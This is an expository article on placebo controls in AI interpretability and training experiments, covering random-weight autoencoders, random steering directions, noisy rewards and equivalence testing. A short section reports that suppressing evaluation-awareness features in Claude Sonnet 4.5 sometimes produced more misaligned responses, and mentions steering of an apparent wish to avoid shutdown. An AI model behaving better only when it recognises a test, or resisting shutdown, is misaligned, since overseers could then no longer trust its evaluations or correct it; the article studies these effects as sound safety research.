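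Random weights preserve the identity of words, as the probing experiments showed. Heap and colleagues go further and ask why activations in a random network should break down into sparse parts at all. They consider two possible causes. One is that text is already sparse, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. If the input is x = Dz + noise, with a sparse z, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

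Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The same sparse z is still there, with new directions WD, so an autoencoder can still find it. The network might also create sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless noise through a small random network, an autoencoder could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input was sparse. They saw both effects in their simplified experiments but don't say which matters more in full-sized models.

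### A comparison that trained models mostly win

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with more measures. They trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-1B, using both the untrained and the trained model. The trained model again scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, this time measured by detection scoring.

Autoencoders on the trained model did clearly better than those on the random model at two tasks. One was *sparse probing*, in which a probe has to identify something like a person's profession or the language of a text from only a few latents. The other tested whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicts a profession. On these measures, autoencoders on the random model did about as well as probing the activations directly, or worse. So the insensitivity that Heap and colleagues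 found is limited to particular scores.

The random model scored better on one measure, *targeted probe perturbation*. This test removes the latents most relevant to one category, such as "dentist", and checks whether the probe for that category gets worse while the probes for other categories don't. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the score measures changes within one model, and that probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. In the sparse-probing tasks, for example, a probe on all of the layer's activations reached 84% accuracy on the random model and 94% on the trained one.

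That is a good reason not to compare the two scores, but it doesn't explain why the random model scored better, because a probe that starts lower has less room to fall. Perhaps the random model's probes depended on a few revealing words, which single-token latents can remove cleanly.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

A random language model is a placebo condition for the language model's training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a placebo for the autoencoder's training instead. They kept the trained language model and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values:

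- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and only the encoder learns.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights largely determine which texts activate each latent, and the decoder and activation thresholds learn.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activations, with 1 being perfect. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates Paris with French. All figures are averages over three seeds.

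| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" full training in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores: the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. In their significance tests, full training beat the frozen versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds each.

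The placebo share also depends on the baseline. Measured from guessing (0.5), the frozen decoder's share on single-latent probing is 87%. But Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 on the same layer by probing individual activations without an autoencoder. Measured from 0.65, the frozen decoder's share is about 59% and the soft-frozen decoder's is 13%. These lower shares are rough because full training scored only 7 points above the raw activations. That small gain is also a problem for anyone who uses this test to show what an autoencoder has learned.

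Causal editing has a similar floor. Its score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing fails the first, passes the second and scores about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.512 and the frozen ones scored between 0.491 and 0.509. These scores are close together because hardly any of the edits worked. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for full training.

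On the middle layer, where editing did work, the soft-frozen decoder is the strongest case for insensitivity. How random it really is, though, is open to question. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to line up with a given concept is practically zero. That is true if lining up means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The freedom to move seems to matter for editing, as the scores fall when the limit gets tighter:

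| Minimum similarity to the starting direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Single-latent probing, by contrast, shows no such trend. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any given concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. The dead salmon study had the same problem of many comparisons. Interpretability scores depended more on the encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5).

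### A test with known features

Nobody knows exactly which concepts a real language model represents, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and level of sparsity. They counted a true direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

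When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only three directions. The fourth type, TopK, which uses a fixed number of active latents for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

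So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, which makes the other failures more informative. But on real activations, TopK had no such advantage over its own frozen versions. The artificial directions occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text, so the recovery rates may not hold for language models.

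Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Some researchers have begun including random dictionaries in their evaluations. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* checks whether autoencoders trained with different seeds learn the same directions, and reports every score next to the score for random directions. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level.

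### Steering and random directions of equal size

*Steering* tests a direction by using it. While a model is writing, researchers add the direction v to its activations x:

x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to collect pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that doesn't, and to average the difference between their activations. If adding v makes the model more flattering, researchers may conclude that v represents flattery.

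Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its behavior. It may make answers less coherent, weaken behaviors learned in safety training, or arbitrarily shift the odds between two options. Adding a random vector of the same length keeps the size of the disturbance but removes its content, so it serves as a placebo for steering.

Steering in a random direction sometimes has a sizeable effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from an outcome labelled "social", with 100 matched seeds per condition. The table gives the change in percentage points. The figures relative to no steering combine the random direction's own effect with the study's comparison against that direction.

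| Strength | Random direction | Towards, against no steering | Away, against no steering | Towards, against random | Away, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | −24.4 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | −32.7 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

After accounting for the random control, steering towards the outcome appears more effective than steering away from it, the reverse of the order without the control. The random direction produced about a quarter of the apparent "away" effect, so most of that effect was specific to the learned direction. The study used only one random direction, and another might have shifted the result the opposite way.

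*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane to control whether a model refuses requests. Rotating within a plane made of two random directions had little or no effect on five of the six models.

A direction that clearly outperforms a random one may still not have the intended meaning. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with directions extracted for particular tasks and compared them with other directions of equal size. In the Llama model, the right direction had an effect of 0.824, and the four others had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In the Qwen model, the right direction had an effect of 0.544 and a random one only 0.175, a placebo share of 32%. But three other structured directions, which weren't meant for the task, had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. An experimenter who used only the random direction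 as a control would have concluded that the Qwen result was specific to the task.

One likely reason is that a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the relatively few directions that matter in the network, so it can be as long as the learned direction and still disturb the model less. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore used two further controls: a direction computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and one matched to the learned direction by how much it changes the model's output on unrelated material.

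Raj steered four models on seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and an apparent wish to avoid being shut down. The learned directions did much better than all three kinds of control. Raj chose the layer and strength to suit the learned directions, which gave them some advantage, but fixed both before the final tests on new examples.

An intervention with a specific effect can also damage general performance. Raj chose settings that lowered accuracy on three standard tests by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then checked them on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit both changed the behaviour as intended and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit. The behaviour scores came from choices between two given answers, and the effects carried over unevenly to free writing.

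### Steering in safety tests

Developers also use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's researchers suppressed internal features related to being evaluated, after which the model said less often that it was being tested and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. The worrying interpretation is that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test. A more mundane one is that disturbing the activations weakened its safety training. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how often equally strong steering in unrelated directions makes responses worse.

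The forum post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* shows how much a comparison with random steering can matter. The experiment steered a model along a direction associated with grading by a machine rather than a person, and used a random vector of equal length as a control. In one simulated scenario, moving from a small negative to a small positive strength raised the rate of harmful behaviour by 34 points with the learned direction and by 6 with the random one. In another, the learned direction raised the rate by 16 points, while the random one lowered it by 16.

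The reported rates for these scenarios are all multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 trials per condition. If so, a 16-point difference is only about two standard errors and could be due to chance. The increase in the first scenario is much better evidence of a specific effect than the increase in the second, where steering in a random direction changed the rate just as much.

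## How to design checks that catch an insensitive experiment

A result can come to depend very little on the intervention in at least five ways, and each calls for a different check.

| How it happens | Check that exposes it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The data already encode the goal | Train on zero or random rewards, and compare with plain copying | The simulated hopper that Li and colleagues trained without its true reward |
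| The model already has the ability | Train the same model on random rewards, then test on new questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from coin flips |
| The score rewards form | Rescore stored responses with another answer extractor, or compare responses of equal length | Box-only extractors on multiple-choice tests |
| The comparison is unequal | Give the baseline the same teacher, prompt and tuning | Feedback from GPT-4 after examples from GPT-3.5 |
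| The tool finds structure in anything | Run the tool on a random network or with random labels | The autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on random language models |

More than one of these can apply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had much of the ability and also started from a low measured baseline, so either check alone would have found only part of the problem.

### Before the experiment

Researchers can run the cheapest check before they train the new method. They take an intervention already known to work and a placebo, and see whether the benchmark gives them clearly different scores. Shin and colleagues screened their datasets this way. The gap between the two scores then serves as a scale for the new method:

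position = (new method − placebo) / (known good intervention − placebo).

A position of 0 means a method is no better than the placebo, and 1 means it is as good as the known intervention. Suppose the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error of the position is then about 0.05 if the gap between the placebo and the known intervention is 50 points, but about 0.35 if the gap is only 7.7 points, which makes a worthless method hard to distinguish from a good one. Both figures ignore the uncertainty in the gap. The screening should use the same model and algorithm as the main experiment, because changing either can change the gap.

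Choosing a benchmark for its large gap also tends to exaggerate the gap. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how training on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. In a small preliminary run, one of the largest changes was on self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources and access its task doesn't need. The share of aligned answers fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on the topic, and the drop on those was 12 points.

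Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. In a training experiment, researchers could write down how much of the effect a placebo would have to reproduce before they would stop crediting the reward.

### Running the placebo

The placebo should get the same number of training steps, settings and saved versions as the real intervention. Researchers can keep information about the goal out of the placebo by fixing the settings on a separate task and applying the same rule to both conditions, such as always testing the last saved version.

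It also helps to measure how much scores move when nothing has changed. Kaplan had every version of the models answer every question twice. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

A placebo compares all of the information in the intervention with none of it, and varying the dose shows what happens in between. Suppose a checker wrongly rewards a fraction a of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* gives the average reward as

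average reward = a + (1 − a − b) · correct reward.

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant a and leaves the correct signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. If researchers flip a fraction η of the rewards, this factor is 1 − 2η. It reaches zero when they flip half, and if they flip more than half, the rewards favour wrong answers.

The effect needn't be proportional to the dose. In one experiment the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500 with clean rewards. It still reached 72.0% when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, keeping about 95% of the gain with a signal only a fifth as strong. With half of the rewards flipped, it learned nothing. An experiment that stopped at 40% would have suggested that the rewards hardly matter, so a series of doses should include one with no information. Researchers should also record how fast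 the score rises, since random errors often slow learning more than they lower the final score. The curve also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped.

Kaplan's dose series shows why the test conditions also matter. Each training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of harmful answers varied. The model trained entirely on correct advice was the placebo. For Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, the table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned answers on self-interest moved from that placebo.

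| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Tested with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |

The training had changed the model, but somebody who tested only with reasoning on, and only up to 75%, would have missed the change and concluded that harmful advice made no difference. Before calling an experiment insensitive, researchers should repeat the test under other settings in which people might use the model.

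The next step is to hold the suspected confound fixed, for instance by using one teacher for every condition. If the suspected confound is the scoring program, this requires no new training. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's stored responses, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

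Finally, the comparison needs repeating on another model family and on fresh test questions. *Checking the Checkers* found that 44 of the 46 studies in its survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. Fresh test sets are often small, so a gain that seems to vanish on one may just be too small for the test to detect. With 30 new questions, one attempt at each, and both scores near 50%, two models would have to differ by about 36 percentage points for an ordinary unpaired test to detect the difference 80% of the time.

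### What 500 questions can detect

Suppose a model scores 70.8% on 500 questions after training on random rewards and 78.5% after training on correct ones, as in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which gives 2.03 points for the first score and 1.84 for the second. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.03² + 1.84²), or about 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the 7.7-point difference then runs from 2.3 to 13.1.

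Researchers can also calculate beforehand how small a difference they could detect. The smallest difference that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, because significance requires 1.96 and the 80% detection rate requires another 0.84. Here that is 7.7 points, so if the true advantage of correct rewards were 7.7 points, one such experiment in five would fail to detect it.

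Both models answered the same questions, however, and they will tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them question by question, which usually reduces the standard error at no cost. For answers that are either right or wrong, the paired standard error is

√((d − D²) / n),

where D is the difference between the scores and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. The independent calculation amounts to assuming that d is about 38%. If the models disagree on only 20% of the questions, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, the interval narrows to between 3.8 and 11.6, and the smallest detectable difference becomes 5.5 points.

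This calculation requires results for each question, matched across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for each problem but did not link them across conditions. This ruled out a paired test by problem, so a claim of equality rested on three runs per condition.

Comparing results question by question can also reveal differences that the average hides. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B whose GSM8K scores differed by only 0.58 points. On 9.1% of the questions, the first version was right and the second was wrong, and on 8.5% the reverse was true, so exactly one version was right on almost 18%. A placebo and a real reward could likewise reach similar scores by improving the answers to different questions.

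Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Kaplan's questions came in groups of six paraphrases, so the analysis treated each group as one independent unit.

All of these standard errors describe two particular trained models and leave out variation between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of s, and there are k runs per condition, then roughly

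(standard error)² = (standard error from questions)² + 2s² / k.

Suppose s is 4 points. With one run per condition and the paired standard error of 2.0, the total is 6.0 points, and a difference of 7.7 is only 1.3 standard errors. With ten runs per condition the total falls to about 2.7 points, and the same difference is 2.9 standard errors. (This slightly overstates the error, because extra runs also average out some of the randomness in the answers.)

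A significance test across questions can find a difference that has nothing to do with the intervention. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they send each word to specialised subnetworks. For one of the two designs it checked, two runs with different random seeds differed significantly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes regression models that divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources.

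### Showing that two results are close enough

Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that finding no significant difference between a placebo and the real intervention doesn't show that they work equally well. The study may be too small to detect a difference, and no study can show that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can instead choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and test whether the data rule out anything larger.

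The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of whether the difference is below the top of the margin and one of whether it is above the bottom. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the results are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a margin of 3 points, using invented results.

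| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Equivalent, with a small real difference |
| 3.5 | 2.7 | −1.8 to 8.8 | −0.9 to 7.9 | Undetermined |
| 7.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 to 11.6 | 4.4 to 11.0 | Different, equivalence not shown |

In the third row, a researcher who looked only for significance might report that the placebo matched the real reward, although the real reward could be almost 9 points better. The second outcome also occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether 12 language models' scores on English and Korean puzzles were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed, although a paired test on some of the puzzles detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of the models.

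The margin should depend on the size of the gain. If correct rewards raise a score by 29.1 points, equivalence within 3 points means a placebo share of roughly 90% to 110%. For a method that gains only 4 points, the same margin would accept a placebo share as low as 25%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a 5-point margin because the gap it mainly studies is 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. *The Deterministic Horizon* also used a 5-point margin, but to rule out an effect that could be 5 points, and acknowledges that an effect of that size could still pass the test.

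Researchers who set no margin in advance can report the narrowest one their data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats this figure as a bound on what the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence. In one of its replications, the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations), but the data ruled out only effects larger than 0.43, so the paper calls the result inconclusive. Very large samples have the opposite problem, since they can make even a trivial effect significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports how tightly the data bound the effect.

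Equivalence takes many questions to establish. Adapting Lakens's formula to paired right-or-wrong answers, the number needed for an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero is about

n = (1.64 + 1.28)² · d / m²,

where m is the margin and d is again the share of questions on which the models disagree. With 20% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, n is about 4,300. With 500 questions, the narrowest practical margin is about 6 points.

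Singh's planning table gives lower numbers, such as 2,164 questions for the knowledge test MMLU at a margin of 2 points, because it uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. With that many questions, if the true difference is zero, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of success, but both succeed only about 60% of the time. For both to succeed 80% of the time, MMLU would need about 3,000 questions.

### When the check itself misleads

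A placebo may have an effect of its own. Kaplan replaced the model's reasoning with meaningless filler text and found that the filler hid roughly half as much of the harmful training's effect as real reasoning did, although this estimate is uncertain. Comparing real reasoning only with filler would have understated the effect of a reasoning phase, but the experiment also included a condition with no reasoning. An untreated group can also change. In the brain-stimulation study that Hunter and colleagues discuss, some people in the group that received no intervention still changed significantly in how accurately they responded.

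A control can also remove part of the intervention's real effect. For instance, comparing only responses of equal length discards any benefit of saying more. Kaplan's results on harmful requests show how the choice of comparison changes the answer. With reasoning on, the original model refused 87.1% of these requests, the placebo version trained on correct medical advice refused 78.6%, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62.3%. The drop is 16.3 points from the placebo, which estimates the effect of the harmful content, and 24.8 points from the original model. Somebody deciding whether to release the model trained on harmful advice needs the second figure, because users would experience the whole drop. Both figures are rough because they come from only 35 requests.

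A test that is too easy can make conditions look equivalent when they aren't. On 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points at a score of 50% but only 0.6 at 98%, so if every condition scores about 98%, the intervals will be narrow enough to fit inside almost any margin. *Response drift* ran equivalence tests among eight models that scored at the ceiling, and a harder test might still separate them. High precision doesn't guarantee that a test will catch a change. Kaplan's questions could detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on and about 8 with reasoning off, yet they missed the change with reasoning on. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* guards against this problem by including a design expected to differ from the others. That design's average loss was 0.033 lower (interval 0.025 to 0.041), so the measure could register a difference of about the size of the study's main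 margin, 0.03.

Grading errors can also make two conditions look more alike. The formula for a noisy reward also applies to a noisy test score. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, every difference between conditions shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.1 − 0.2, or 0.7. A true difference of 4 points is then measured as 2.8 points, which falls within a 3-point margin. As long as the grader makes the same errors in every condition, the placebo share is unaffected, because both gains shrink by the same factor. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that pull results towards zero, and suggest that positive controls may work better.

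Choosing the best of many runs raises the reported score even when the runs differ only by noise. If eight versions of a model are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 2.8 points above the average, or 5.7 points if the standard deviation is 4. If researchers report the best of eight real runs beside a single placebo run, they will make a useless intervention look effective. If they do the reverse, they may wrongly dismiss a useful one. Reporting the average of all runs avoids both errors, as does choosing a run on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

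### Reporting standards

Standards for reporting such checks are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance open until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out of its scope how to build evaluations and how to interpret their results.

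*Checking the Checkers* proposes a reporting protocol for RLVR studies that includes the random-reward and format-reward baselines and the additional model families that Shao and colleagues recommend. The protocol also includes benchmarks published after the model's training data ends, a contamination test, results from both the final and the best checkpoint, and a measure of variation between runs. Under Singh's standard, researchers who claim that two models are equivalent should declare a margin, run the paired test, report how often the models disagree, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the results for each question.

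Current practice falls well short of this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance, or with question-level results for the tasks on which it rested. Tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, implement methods that are decades old, so a lack of software is not the main obstacle.

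Requiring a control doesn't ensure that researchers choose a good one. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical papers that used negative controls. Of these, 43.5% did not specify which bias the control was meant to detect, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the biases of the main comparison. For a placebo reward, the equivalent would be to explain what information the placebo removes, what it keeps, and what effect it might have by itself.
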